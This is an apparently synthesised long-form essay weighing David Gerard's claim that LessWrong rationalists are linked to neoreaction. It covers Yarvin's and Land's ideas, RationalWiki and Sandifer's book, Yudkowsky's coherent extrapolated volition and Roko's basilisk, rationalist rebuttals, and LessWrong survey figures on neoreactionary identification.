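# David Gerard on the alleged links between LessWrong rationalism and neoreaction

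## LessWrong, neoreaction and David Gerard

David Gerard is a Wikipedia administrator and writer. Since about 2014 he has argued that the community around the website LessWrong has ties to neoreaction, an online political movement that rejects democracy and equality and favours rule by a monarch or a corporate-style executive. Members of the community, who call themselves rationalists, try to reason more accurately, and many fear that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. Rationalists reply that neoreactionaries were a small minority whom their leading writers rejected, and some accuse Gerard of manufacturing the association through Wikipedia. Most of the disputed events took place on a few blogs and wikis between 2006 and 2014.

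### LessWrong

In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, became the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, a group blog about how human judgement goes wrong. In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, where anyone who registered could post and comment. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Yudkowsky's essays, which readers call the Sequences, explain how to notice cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) and adjust beliefs to evidence using Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability.

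AI was a central topic on LessWrong because it was central to Yudkowsky's thinking. He first campaigned to bring about the Singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and change becomes very fast. Later he concluded that a powerful AI, carelessly designed, could kill everyone. By then he had already helped to found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on making such systems safe. Teaching people to reason served the same cause, because those who thought carefully might take an odd-sounding danger seriously, and some of their charitable giving might reach his organisation. Yudkowsky also drew readers with a serial Harry Potter story, which he began in 2010. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 readers, a quarter had found LessWrong through it.

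Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, was among the site's most popular authors. In 2013 he started his own blog, Slate Star Codex, and much of the community's conversation moved there. He now writes Astral Codex Ten.

The site attracted "intelligent autodidacts cynical about institutions", according to TracingWoodgrains, a pseudonymous blogger who published a long and hostile essay about Gerard in 2024. Users discussed subjects avoided in polite company, such as IQ, and generally heard people out before dismissing them. They also used the slogan "politics is the mind-killer" to warn that party loyalties spoil reasoning. Gerard came to object to both the open discussion and the slogan, which he thought let users keep a libertarian outlook without having to defend it.

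### Neoreaction in its founders' words

Curtis Yarvin, a programmer, started the blog Unqualified Reservations in 2007 under the pen name Mencius Moldbug. His first post, "A formalist manifesto", treated the United States as a badly run corporation. In a passage the blog emptywheel quotes, he wrote that the president has about as much effect on America's actions as the emperor has on Japan's. His remedy, formalism, was to find out who really holds power, recognise them as owners, and let them decide what to do with the property.

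Yarvin worked out the design in *Against political freedom* (August 2007) and named it neocameralism, after the governing philosophy of Frederick the Great of Prussia. To a neocameralist, he wrote, "a state is a business which owns a country". Investors hold tradable shares, and each share carries one vote and a fixed fraction of the state's profit. The shareholders elect a board, which hires and fires the managers. Residents are customers and have no vote.

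Yarvin argues that such a state would treat people well to protect its share price. Suppose the state is funded by a property tax at a rate fixed by contract. Every owner registers a price for their property, pays tax on it, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Owners therefore avoid setting the price too high, which would raise their tax, or too low, which would lose them the property. State revenue then rises only when property values rise, so any policy that makes the country a worse place to live costs the shareholders money. A state that broke its own laws would also drive away customers, which would lower its share price.

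Residents would keep personal freedom, such as the freedom to trade, to choose their own medical treatment and to publish, but lose political freedom, by which Yarvin means any activity aimed at changing government policy. In his ideal state people could say whatever they liked, because nothing they said could affect the management. He named Singapore and Dubai as rough approximations, though he granted that neither is a paradise. The weak point is enforcement, since by Yarvin's own account no higher authority makes the state keep its word. A resident wronged by the managers, who command the army, can therefore do little except leave. A later scheme, Patchwork, partly addresses this with what the archive of Unqualified Reservations describes as "sovereign joint-stock republics with cryptographic governance".

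Yarvin's other lasting idea is "the Cathedral", a kind of church that he said had taught most people to find all this repellent. Daily Kos' *Neoreactionarism When Gramsci met Ayn Rand* (2022) quotes a short definition of it as "journalism plus academia". Yarvin set out the historical argument in *OL9* (2008), a chapter of his *Open Letter to Open-Minded Progressives*. It starts from a 1924 textbook passage in which the historian Carlton Hayes described American Protestants as split between mainstream "Progressive" or "Modernist" believers and stubborn "Fundamentalists". Yarvin concluded that modern progressivism is that mainstream Protestantism with God removed. He then asked readers to imagine an America in which Harvard and Yale were fundamentalist seminaries and fundamentalists held every influential post that progressives hold now. Anyone would call it a theocracy, he wrote, so the real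 America must be an "atheocracy" with an official creed. On his account, the Cathedral is a decentralised set of institutions that preach one doctrine without anyone directing them.

Hayes's passage is good evidence that progressive Protestants existed in 1924, but much weaker evidence that newspapers and universities eighty years later were their church. In the same chapter, Yarvin attacks the belief he most wanted the Cathedral to give up, that human populations do not differ in inherited intelligence. He called this its central dogma and thought the evidence for it little better than the evidence for the Holy Trinity. Critics call his view scientific racism. It matters to the quarrel with LessWrong because race and IQ was the subject there that Gerard found hardest to tolerate.

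The British philosopher Nick Land is neoreaction's second founder, and The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right* treats him as the movement's other pole. His long 2012 online essay, *The Dark Enlightenment*, gave the movement its alternative name. In *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, Elizabeth Sandifer, a critic of the movement and a friend of Gerard's, describes the essay as mostly a summary of Moldbug and a commentary on him. Land adds an argument about time, which he takes from the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe. It holds that a king has reason to preserve his country's value because he owns it, while an elected politician has the use of it for only a few years and does best to spend the treasury, since whatever he leaves goes to his opponents. Land concludes that democracy "is not merely doomed, it is doom itself". Under his programme, which he summarises as "No voice, free exit", people would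 stop seeking a say in government and compete for the right to leave it.

Land reached these conclusions by a very different route from Yarvin, who wanted order and good management. Land is an accelerationist. He sees capitalism as a self-reinforcing process that leads to artificial intelligence, and he welcomes the prospect of that process escaping human control. Yudkowsky fears much the same future and has spent his career trying to prevent it.

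In 2014 all this was a niche interest, and Yarvin had largely stopped posting. He has since won praise from the investor Peter Thiel and from figures in the Trump administration, including Vice-President JD Vance, BBC News reported in July 2026 in *Meet the crypto billionaires*. Beauchamp (2026), in *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin*, remembers him as "a fun curiosity" of about fifteen years ago who went on to influence Vance, Thiel and Elon Musk. Land has also become more prominent. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called him his "favorite philosopher", according to *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, a profile on the site Kritik Bakis. But praise from these figures does not show that they follow Yarvin's ideas. Thiel said in 2023 that he did not think those ideas would work, and an adviser to Vance has said that Vance and Yarvin had met "like once".

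Yarvin's views may have changed, as well as his audience. In *Moldbug Sold Out* (2025), Scott Alexander argues that the early blog offered "genuinely interesting speculations" on new forms of autocracy and admitted the horrors of twentieth-century dictatorship, and that Yarvin later abandoned this in favour of a populist strongman. The 2007 text partly supports this account. Yarvin calls totalitarian states gangster states and says that a dictator has little in common with the chief executive he proposes. But he also writes that a government must be able to ban political organisations, so he was not a liberal even then.

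### David Gerard

Gerard has been a volunteer Wikipedia administrator since 2004. He has made more than 200,000 edits and served for a time as its press contact in the United Kingdom. He also edits RationalWiki, a satirical site that opponents of pseudoscience and the religious right set up in 2007. He joined a year later, made some 30,000 edits and became its system administrator. Outside the wikis, he is best known for attacking cryptocurrency in the books *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* and *Libra Shrugged*. In 2024 he and the journalist Amy Castor started Pivot to AI, a news site that attacks the AI industry.

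The fullest account of Gerard's years on LessWrong is by TracingWoodgrains, who calls him a malicious critic of the rationalists and tells readers not to expect a disinterested account. Gerard declined to comment for the essay. Its most useful part is its many quotations from comments that Gerard posted in public, mostly under his own name. But an opponent of Gerard chose those quotations and supplied the theory of his motives that connects them.

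Gerard at first admired LessWrong and teased it. In an early RationalWiki article about the site, he praised its essays as "very interesting" and complained of a "personality cult" around Yudkowsky. He started commenting on LessWrong in October 2010, writing in his introduction, "LessWrong irritating me seems good for me." He went on to post more than three thousand comments, most of them civil and earnest. He remarked that the site was less weird than he had expected, liked the number of "really smart people" there, and made lists of what he had gained from taking part. He described LessWrong to RationalWiki's readers as their "teetotalling and disapproving older brother". Yudkowsky gave him detailed criticism of a RationalWiki article on cold fusion and said that Gerard, though often critical, was not a troll.

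An episode from just before Gerard's arrival interested him for years. In July 2010 a user named Roko had posted a thought experiment now known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical beast whose glance kills. In it, a future superintelligent AI, otherwise benevolent, wants to have come into existence as early as possible. It cannot affect the past directly, but if people in the present can predict that it will punish everyone who knew of it and failed to help build it, that prediction might frighten them into helping. The argument drew on Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, in which agents who can predict one another's reasoning may influence each other without contact. By its logic, reading the argument would make a person liable to punishment. Yudkowsky thought the argument failed, because an AI that already existed would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. He nevertheless deleted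 the post and banned the subject for five years, fearing that it would distress readers and that some variant might work. The ban made the basilisk famous. Gerard called it "a defining moment in the history of LessWrong", and from early 2013 he returned to RationalWiki's article on it hundreds of times. Sandifer took the title of her book from it.

Gerard's tone towards LessWrong changed over 2013. In the middle of the year he was complaining about "the racists, sexists and Libertarians" on the site and the assumption that their positions were fine to hold. By early 2014 he found "quite a lot of LW utterly offputting and repellent". He was then starting to work steadily on RationalWiki's article about neoreaction, and he stopped being a regular on LessWrong that year. TracingWoodgrains reports that, for a time, Gerard acknowledged he had seen only incidental encounters between rationalists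 and neoreactionaries.

TracingWoodgrains presents Gerard's turn against LessWrong as the story of a spurned lover. On this reading, Gerard watched a hostile new right invade the internet he had helped to build, fell out with Wikipedia's arbitrators in 2013 over an article on a transgender public figure, and made LessWrong the scapegoat because he was already involved there. That may be right, but the quotations also fit a simpler explanation. Gerard objected to talk of race and IQ while he was still on good terms with the site, and stopped going to its meetups after someone raised the subject at one. When he then encountered neoreaction, which built a politics on such talk, he had a reason to connect it with LessWrong that had nothing to do with hurt feelings, though this doesn't settle whether he was right to do so.

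### Four things "link" can mean

People on both sides of the quarrel speak of a "link" between LessWrong and neoreaction, and the word covers at least four different claims.

The alleged link can mean that some people were both rationalists and neoreactionaries. How many there were depends on whom one counts. A survey of users measures how many accept the neoreactionary label, but it misses people who read Yarvin with interest and would never call themselves his followers. It also doesn't show how prominent the few self-described neoreactionaries were.

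A link can also mean that neoreactionaries wrote in the same comment threads and on the same blogs as rationalists. This is fairly easy to check in archives, but it proves the least, because anyone could register on LessWrong, and a long thread under a neoreactionary's comment may consist of people disagreeing with him.

A claim of shared ideas is harder to test. Yarvin distrusted universities and the press, thought heredity important, and liked to redesign institutions from first principles. Each of these tendencies also appears among some rationalists. But two groups may share an idea because both took it from an older source, and both audiences included many libertarian programmers. People can also share a premise and reach different conclusions, as Land and Yudkowsky did on AI.

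The dates rule out the boldest claim, that LessWrong produced neoreactionary doctrine. Yarvin published his plan for the corporate state in August 2007 and was writing about the Cathedral by June 2008, before LessWrong opened in February 2009. The site could still have supplied the doctrine with readers.

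## The case for a link: RationalWiki and Neoreaction a Basilisk

Gerard and his allies have mostly argued that neoreaction drew followers and some of its ideas from the community around LessWrong. They make this case most fully in RationalWiki's article on neoreaction and in Sandifer's book *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, both of which Gerard worked on.

### RationalWiki's article

The March 2021 version of RationalWiki's article *Neoreactionary movement* traces the subculture to libertarian technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, especially the transhumanists among them, who hope to overcome human limits through technology. It says that Moldbug commented extensively on Overcoming Bias. Michael Anissimov, who wrote for the neoreactionary blog More Right, had worked at the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. The article also says that LessWrong was for years "the only place you'd see these ideas"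 outside the neoreactionaries' own blogs. Gerard worked steadily on the article from early 2014, but it has many authors, so his involvement doesn't show that he wrote any particular sentence.

The editors cite no source for this part of the history. Yarvin's comments on Overcoming Bias are the easiest part to accept, but they show only that he joined discussions on someone else's blog. By the editors' account, he started out as a commenter on the right-wing blog 2Blowhards, which ran "A formalist manifesto" as a guest post in April 2007. In a 2022 Current Affairs interview, *The Strange and Terrifying Ideas of Neoreactionaries*, Sandifer said instead that Yarvin got his initial readership on Overcoming Bias before leaving for his own blog. Some readers may well have followed him from there, but if RationalWiki has the order right, he did not owe his start to the rationalists.

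Anissimov is stronger evidence, because he worked for Yudkowsky's own organisation and became a fairly prominent neoreactionary. His six principles of the movement begin "People are not equal. They never will be", and then endorse hierarchy and traditional sex roles and call for an end to democracy. In a 2013 post he tried to reconcile these views with transhumanism. According to RationalWiki's editors, he thought ordinary people were too self-interested to use the coming technologies responsibly, and that a new aristocracy should control them because unrestricted access might lead to the collapse of civilisation or even human extinction. MIRI shares the fear that technology could end humanity, but giving control to an aristocracy is not part of its programme, and one former employee's views cannot show what his employer believed. Anissimov has also given his own account of where his politics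 came from.

The same article contains a counterexample to the claim that LessWrong was the only outside venue for these ideas. Its editors credit the movement's name to Arnold Kling, a libertarian blogger who wrote about "The Neo-Reactionaries" on the economics blog EconLog in July 2010. So at least one widely read libertarian site was discussing them more than three years before TechCrunch introduced them to a general audience in November 2013. It could still be true that someone outside the far right was more likely to encounter neoreaction on LessWrong than almost anywhere else. That would also explain why Gerard, who spent years there, thought the connection obvious.

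RationalWiki concedes that Yudkowsky "explicitly repudiated neoreaction", cited Scott Alexander's long rebuttal of it, the *Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, and kept insisting that he wanted nothing to do with the movement. The neoreactionaries took offence and left, many of them for the comment section of Alexander's blog. RationalWiki also says that neoreactionary ideas are "of no importance" to Yudkowsky's, while his remain important to the formation of theirs. As a sign of his influence, it mentions that neoreactionaries had put him on a home-made trading card in a set called "Heroes of the Dark Enlightenment" before he told them to go away.

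A one-way influence is a much smaller charge than the word "link" suggests, and the editors do little to show what the influence was. They say neoreactionaries first came to LessWrong because of transhumanism. They also complain that in both Moldbug's and Yudkowsky's prose, references lead to further references and seldom to solid support. Elsewhere in the article, they describe many neoreactionaries as disappointed libertarians and quote Yarvin's description of his own path as "from Mises to Carlyle", from a free-market economist to a Victorian admirer of strong rulers, neither of whom was a rationalist.

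The editors accuse Yarvin of "a sort of genetic fallacy on steroids", because he thought that showing a modern idea descended from an old one was enough to treat them as the same. That is a fair criticism of his argument that progressives are really Protestants. It is also the editors' best argument against reading too much into ancestry, since it applies equally to anyone who holds LessWrong answerable for neoreaction because some neoreactionaries had read Yudkowsky.

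### MIRI's goal and the neoreactionary goal

The article's boldest claim is that, although Yudkowsky rejects neoreaction, MIRI's goal "closely resembles the neoreactionary goal". The editors describe that goal as a single sovereign AI that rules all of human space forever, for everyone's good. Their footnote cites LessWrong's wiki entry on coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for what such an AI should do.

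In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) set out to define "Friendliness", his term for the objective of an AI that is safe and good for humanity. He joked that the text would be out of date by late June, when he planned "to have an unexpected insight". The paper appeared three years before Yarvin's blog, so Yudkowsky did not take his proposal from neoreaction, whatever it has in common with Yarvin's.

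The proposal starts from a difficulty about giving orders to a very powerful machine. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the entry RationalWiki cites, explains that it would not be enough to program in what we think we want, since we may be wrong about it. The AI should instead predict what we would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky's definition, which *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* quotes, calls this "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished to be, and "had grown up farther together". The three words of the name correspond to parts of the procedure:

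- **Volition** is what a person would want, as distinct from what they happen to ask for.
- **Extrapolated** means that the AI works out how that person's wishes would change with more knowledge, more time to think and a better character. It does this for humanity as a whole.
- **Coherent** means that the AI looks for the wishes on which these improved versions of people converge.

The definition also applies to the procedure itself, so our wishes are to be extrapolated and interpreted as we would wish. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* specifies that the people consulted are "currently existing humans". In its scenario, they know everything the AI knows and can consider all the arguments. Nearly all of them might then want not to be turned into paperclips, a standard example of what a badly designed AI could do to us, while still disagreeing about other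 things. The proposal is meant only for builders who are "extremely confident" that they can make an AI pursue such a complicated target.

RationalWiki's comparison holds for the concentration of power. An AI able to carry out humanity's extrapolated wishes everywhere would be stronger than any government in history. It would act without a vote, on a prediction of what people would want, which might differ from what they tell it. Yarvin also wanted an unelected ruler who would govern well, and he relied on good design to keep that ruler honest. If either design failed, the people living under it would have no obvious way to fix it.

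But the two rulers would serve different people, so the phrase "for the good of all" fits Yudkowsky's goal but makes Yarvin's sound more generous than it is. Everyone's wishes count in Yudkowsky's proposal, including those of people who own nothing. In Yarvin's state, the residents' welfare is only a means to the shareholders' profit. Sandifer, a critic of both men, told Current Affairs that running California as a corporate monarchy would be "explicitly for profit".

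Moldbug and Yudkowsky also give different reasons for accepting a ruler. RationalWiki quotes a 2008 passage in which Moldbug defends order for its own sake. Perhaps it has some moral justification, he writes, "But probably not." He thinks order is good simply because the alternative is violence or politics. The actions of Yudkowsky's AI, by contrast, could be justified only by the fact that people would want them on reflection.

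The phrase "a single sovereign" also misdescribes what the neoreactionaries wanted. The article's very next paragraph describes Moldbug's world as one of "many little autonomous princedoms". The theory needs many states because competition for residents is supposed to discipline Yarvin's managers, and Land's slogan "No voice, free exit" requires somewhere to go. A single AI governing all of human space would leave no exit, so it would be a poor sovereign by neoreaction's own standards. Anissimov's plan for an aristocracy that controls dangerous technology is closer to RationalWiki's sentence, though it too would exclude most of humanity from the decision.

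A better objection to coherent extrapolated volition doesn't involve neoreaction. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who wants a good hunt and to become chief, with a computer scientist absorbed in a puzzle about a mathematical game. Knowledge and upbringing change what people want, sometimes beyond recognition. If the AI's idealised version of the hunter no longer cares about hunting, it is unclear in what sense the AI is carrying out the hunter's wishes. Rulers have long claimed to know their subjects' true interests better than the subjects do, and critics can reasonably suspect Yudkowsky's machine of the same paternalism. But that suspicion applies to many schemes for benevolent rule, most of them far older than Yarvin's.

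### Sandifer's book

*Neoreaction a Basilisk* grew out of Sandifer's interest in Yudkowsky, Moldbug and Land as writers. In Eruditorum Press' *Saturday Waffling (April 23rd, 2016)*, she called it a "fifty-thousand word piece of madness" and Gerard its "beta tester". She and Gerard had been online friends for more than a decade, since their days on Wikipedia. A Kickstarter campaign paid for special editions in 2016, and the ordinary edition followed in 2017 with the subtitle *Essays On and Around the Alt-Right*.

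By his own account, Gerard did more than testing. In a May 2016 post announcing the campaign, he wrote that he had "begged to preview" the book and had ended up researching, editing, copyediting and helping with the publicity. The work took six months, and he called it "a sheer delight". By then the campaign had raised about $3,000 in eighteen hours.

According to a description quoted in the same post, the book uses its three main subjects as "a loosely stitched together foundation" for something odder. Sandifer builds on them with the television series *Hannibal*, the horror writer Thomas Ligotti, Alan Turing and John Milton. In a July 2016 review, one of the book's backers called it "philosophy-as-horror", organised around the rationalists, the neoreactionaries and the alt-right and where they intersect. The reviewer took its main argument to be that reason needs empathy and imagination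 to get beyond "a small and circumscribed vision of the world". Going further than logic can take us means accepting uncertainty, so Sandifer chooses not to resolve everything at the end.

*Neoreaction a Basilisk* gives Moldbug, Land and Yudkowsky different roles. Sandifer regards Moldbug's philosophy as indefensible, but thinks his theory of the Cathedral begins with a real observation, that powerful institutions set the limits of acceptable opinion. She told Current Affairs that he never counts finance among those institutions, even though a billionaire can buy a large social media platform. She calls him a failed Marxist "in the same way that Jupiter is a failed star", a phrase she borrowed from her co-author Jack Graham. Land interests her as a fellow former humanities academic who moves between left-wing approaches she likes and right-wing ones that appal her. She wrote in 2016 that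 she included Yudkowsky because she "needed someone who wasn't evil".

She wrote that in Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction, Rationalism, and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a reply to complaints that the book smeared rationalists by association, a worry Yudkowsky had also raised. "Eliezer Yudkowsky is not a neoreactionary," she wrote. She said he had repudiated the philosophy and been actively hostile to its worst beliefs, and she offered to edit any passage that suggested otherwise. Her main complaint was that he was a "crackpot" with no significant accomplishments in AI. She added that the book also discusses the anti-colonial theorist Frantz Fanon, and nobody would conclude from this that Land is black.

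That is a good answer to the charge that she called Yudkowsky a neoreactionary, but a weaker answer to the charge of association, because the book's title mentions the basilisk and not Fanon. Sandifer admitted as much: "Obviously I'm insinuating something." She also explained that the book was not meant to prove the connection, which she took to be self-evident. Readers who want evidence for it will therefore find her blog post more useful than the book.

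### Sandifer's list of connections

The post lists the connections quickly, and they vary a great deal in strength. Some of them concern people, and Sandifer first names a pseudonymous blogger active in both circles, then Anissimov, whose blog title, More Right, was an obvious play on LessWrong. She also names Scott Alexander, who had written both a sympathetic summary of neoreactionary philosophy and one of the most-linked refutations of it. She thought the summary was the better essay and the refutation "bogged down in tiny details". RationalWiki's editors, by contrast, rely on the refutation when they write that neoreactionaries' checkable claims often turn out to be false. Alexander's place in the case for a link complicates it, because he is both one of its main examples and neoreaction's best-known critic.

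The blogger replied in the comments that the alt-right kept getting angry with him for associating with "the maybe 1/3 of the rationalists" who had not blocked him. He was joking, at least in part, and the fraction is a guess. But if it is roughly right, he was well known among rationalists and most of them did not want to hear from him, which gives some support to both sides of the argument over a link.

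Other evidence consists of chains of acquaintance. A lightly disguised Alexander appears in a novella by Land and voices a theory about the Great Filter, the unknown obstacle that may stop life from spreading through the galaxy. Robin Hanson coined that term, and Moldbug commented on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. This shows that Land read rationalists and found them useful for fiction, but it isn't evidence that they agreed with him. Sandifer also thinks Moldbug attacks Yudkowsky with the ardour of "an ex-believer", which is a guess about Moldbug's state of mind. Taken at face value, the attacks are evidence that the two men disagreed.

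Sandifer wrote that Moldbug and Yudkowsky shared a patron in Peter Thiel, and in 2022 she said more bluntly that Thiel had "bankrolled" both. Thiel was not a politically neutral donor. RationalWiki quotes his 2009 essay, in which he said he no longer believed that freedom and democracy were compatible. Still, Sandifer gives no sums or dates, and a shared funder is weaker evidence of a link than it seems. An investor can back one man for his views on government and another for his views on AI, and neither recipient has to care what the other thinks. The funding would be stronger evidence if Thiel had made it conditional on politics, or if MIRI's work had moved towards his political views, but Sandifer offers no evidence of either.

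Her most substantial claim rests on testimony. Numerous people who were active on LessWrong in its busier days told her that "a significant chunk of the community" was vocally neoreactionary, and that a larger group thought the ideas worth taking seriously. She concluded that, at the very least, this was disproportionate compared with the rest of the world. Gerard is the only one of these witnesses she names, and she recommends him as a source for the details. But her conclusion is modest and quite likely true. Neoreactionaries were so rare in the general population that even 2 or 3 percent of LessWrong users would have been highly disproportionate. The claim is therefore compatible with the surveys that rationalists cite in their defence, and it leaves open whether the site converted people to neoreaction or only attracted people who already held those views.

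More recent evidence comes from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, responding to TracingWoodgrains' 2024 essay about Gerard, *Reliable Sources*. *Reliable Sources* described rationalists and neoreactionaries as distinct groups that disliked each other. The commenter wrote that this might once have been true but no longer seemed to be, and that the overlap was no longer only online, citing Manifest, a forecasting conference, and an afterparty of Yarvin's. One party is weak evidence about a whole community, but it suggests that the question of a link remained open after the neoreactionaries left LessWrong.

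RationalWiki and Sandifer are not independent sources. Gerard worked on the wiki's neoreaction article and did research for *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, and Sandifer calls him the primary author of RationalWiki's page on Roko's basilisk, so their agreement is to be expected. This overlap doesn't make the claims false, and the wiki article cites the book only on matters other than the alleged link, such as neoreactionaries' hostility to empathy. Wikipedia's use of writing about the book later became a separate dispute.

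Sandifer's tone hardened over the years. In 2016 she wrote that the basilisk "didn't actually freak out a huge number of people" and counted Yudkowsky among "the good guys". In the 2022 interview she said that his followers, broadly speaking, had had an "epic meltdown" over it. She called Alexander "a gateway to outright fascist ideas", pointing to his belief that IQ is heritable, and described the people she had been discussing as "very, very evil". Yarvin had gained admirers among Republican candidates in the meantime, which gave her reason to take him more seriously. But later events could not change how many people had panicked in 2010, so her earlier, more careful statement deserves more weight on that point.

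### Gerard on AI doom

In a later article, from June 2023, Castor and Gerard traced the warnings of AI doom to "LessWrong's Eliezer Yudkowsky" and listed getting Thiel to fund MIRI among his few achievements. They did not accuse him of fraud but called him "completely sincere", which they wrote might be scarier. The article doesn't mention the claim about neoreaction.

Castor and Gerard argue in a familiar way, however, tracing an idea to LessWrong and then looking at who funds the people promoting it. They discuss a one-sentence public statement, promoted by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They note that the center got about 90 per cent of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. From this and other business ties they conclude that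 "the same small group of tech funders" wants the public to worry about science fiction and overlook the harm their companies do, above all to workers. The worry by 2023 was that LessWrong had given the technology industry a useful distraction, whereas in 2016 it had been that the site had given room to enemies of democracy.

The funding is a reason to examine the warnings closely, but it cannot show that they are wrong. Castor and Gerard also weaken their own account of the warnings' origin by tracing the doom scenarios back to a 1920 play about robots and perhaps to *Frankenstein*. Yudkowsky did not invent the fear, though he may have done more than anyone to turn such stories into a cause.

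Gerard's *Pivot to AI* now covers "the latest foolishness from the AI bubble" every weekday. In March and April 2026, most of its subjects were commercial, including OpenAI's finances, lay-offs and chatbots replacing journalists. Gerard still used doom as a term of abuse, as in the web address of an April post on a reshuffle at Microsoft, which describes the executive Mustafa Suleyman as becoming an "AI doomsday crank".

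## The rationalist reply: a small minority, openly rejected

Rationalists reply that their leading writers reject neoreaction, that it has a small following on LessWrong, and that the two groups overlap because both like contrarian blogs. LessWrong's archive contains much of the evidence for this reply and some of the best evidence against it.

### Yudkowsky and his readers

In November 2012 a LessWrong user who had seen several people recommend Mencius Moldbug asked why Moldbug was so popular there. Another replied that several people out of hundreds needed no explanation. The first user admitted to having mistaken "a small but noticeable minority" for a consensus. Yudkowsky later added an answer at the top of the page, saying "he's not popular here." Apart from that thread, he could not remember anyone discussing Moldbug on the site in the past year or so. He was writing because the page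 had become one of the first Google results for Moldbug's name. He accused journalists of pretending that Moldbug was popular on LessWrong, and named Klint Finley, who wrote TechCrunch's 2013 article on neoreaction.

The discussion below his note partly supports him. Many commenters disliked Moldbug's work, complaining that he took far too long to reach a point, got the history of American civil rights wrong, and misread temperature records in an essay on global warming, which one of them called "bollocks". But several had plainly read a great deal of him. One was convinced that his account of how democracy works in practice was correct, and asked for counterarguments. Another had learned from him that undemocratic systems "can make sense". Readers could find him persuasive without calling themselves neoreactionaries.

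Yudkowsky rejected neoreaction again in April 2016, in a Tumblr post that began "This isn't going to work, but for the record". TracingWoodgrains reports that he wanted people to block neoreactionaries and delete their comments, because arguing with trolls only encouraged them. Yarvin, in turn, called rationalists humourless servants of power in his one blog post about LessWrong, and referred to the site as "Less Wrongthink".

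Yudkowsky's own view is not in serious doubt, and Sandifer also acknowledged it on Eruditorum Press. But Yudkowsky could not speak for everyone who used his site, and advice to delete neoreactionaries' comments suggests that some neoreactionaries were commenting.

He took the same approach to Sandifer's book. When she sent out review copies in 2016, he told people to stop talking about it and referred to it only as "CENSORED", according to Eruditorum Press' *Basilisk a Reaction*, her round-up of early responses. Other rationalists read it closely. The blogger nostalgebraist wrote a long series of posts with a mixed verdict, which led Sandifer to strengthen a few passages in her draft. Another reviewer gave what she considered sensible reasons for disliking the book, and was horrified mainly by the views of Thomas Ligotti, one of the writers it discusses. A third imitated her style in a review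 of about ten parts that deliberately left out Part 9, a joke about an instalment that Moldbug never wrote. Sandifer was publicising her Kickstarter campaign at the time, so her selection isn't a fair sample of rationalist opinion, but it does show that some of Yudkowsky's admirers knew Moldbug's work well enough to joke about its gaps.

### Scott Alexander's long argument with neoreaction

Alexander did what Yudkowsky advised against, publishing a sympathetic summary of reactionary philosophy in March 2013 and the *Anti-Reactionary FAQ* later that year. The FAQ was about 30,000 words long and addressed in particular the claims of Michael Anissimov, the former Singularity Institute employee. One LessWrong user later suggested, half in jest, that the summary had caused neoreaction to be associated with LessWrong. Another replied that this was "just wrong", because three reactionary users had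 stopped commenting there in 2012, before the summary appeared.

About ten years later, Alexander reviewed the episode in Astral Codex Ten's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?* and tentatively concluded that it had not been worth it. Neoreactionaries had assumed that anyone who engaged with them must like them, and they commented on his blog for years. Neoreaction's enemies assumed the same, harassed him and tried to get him cancelled. Yudkowsky's advice not to argue looks better after this experience, though without the FAQ there would be much less evidence that rationalists had rejected neoreaction for considered reasons.

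Alexander called the movement "stillborn", a few hundred people playing at monarchy online. It had wanted competent elites to rule, but in 2016 the American right chose Donald Trump, a populist. Young people looking for an edgier conservatism went to the alt-right, which communicated in jokes and tweets while neoreactionaries wrote 10,000-word essays. Then Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine and Xi Jinping's handling of the Chinese economy weakened the claim that dictators are at least competent. He admitted that the last point might be premature.

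Alexander also thought that neoreaction contained "a few interesting ideas and many terrible ideas", and that other movements had since taken up the interesting ones. Neoreactionaries noticed, for example, that the United States used to build housing and public works faster and more cheaply, and concluded that the past was better in general and that its morals should return. Alexander accepts only the observation. He sees something close to neoreaction's original spirit in charter cities, where a country lets a company develop a small piece of its land. In his version, the country makes sure that the company respects human rights, and people choose whether to live there. So at least one leading rationalist agreed with the neoreactionaries on some things, mostly the problems they noticed and much less the remedies.

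Alexander's claim in the retrospective that neoreaction "went nowhere" became harder to maintain as Yarvin gained admirers in Washington. Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay on Yarvin's turn to populism describes the safeguards that Yarvin had abandoned. Yarvin's early blog had called for a board able to dismiss the ruler, a ruler who never sought office, and weapons that would fire only with a cryptographic key, so that troops loyal to a dismissed ruler could not use them. Alexander took sixteen such conditions from the old posts and judged that the Trump administration met none of them.

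In the essay, Alexander also answers Yarvin's more recent argument that companies are small monarchies and work better than governments. He replies that a company can manage without separation of powers because the state stops the chief executive from keeping the shareholders' money, whereas a state has no higher authority to restrain its ruler. This is a serious objection to Yarvin's politics, and it does not depend on disliking him. Yet Alexander also says he enjoyed reading Unqualified Reservations in 2013 and hoped the neoreactionaries would "take the good parts, ditch the rest". His critics can fairly call that sympathy, provided they add that he had written a short book's worth of argument against their conclusions.

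### The survey figures

LessWrong's surveys show roughly how large the minority was. While the 2012 survey was unfinished, a commenter counted 16 people who called themselves "Moldbuggian" and two who chose "reactionary", compared with about 90 each for "libertarian" and "progressive". Yudkowsky later gave the final total as 30. The table's counts for 2013 and 2014 are calculated from rounded percentages that Alexander and another LessWrong user reported.

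| Survey | Respondents | Neoreactionaries | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,195 | 30 | 2.5% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | about 50 | about 3% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | about 30 | about 2% |
| 2016 | 3,060 | 28 | 0.9% |

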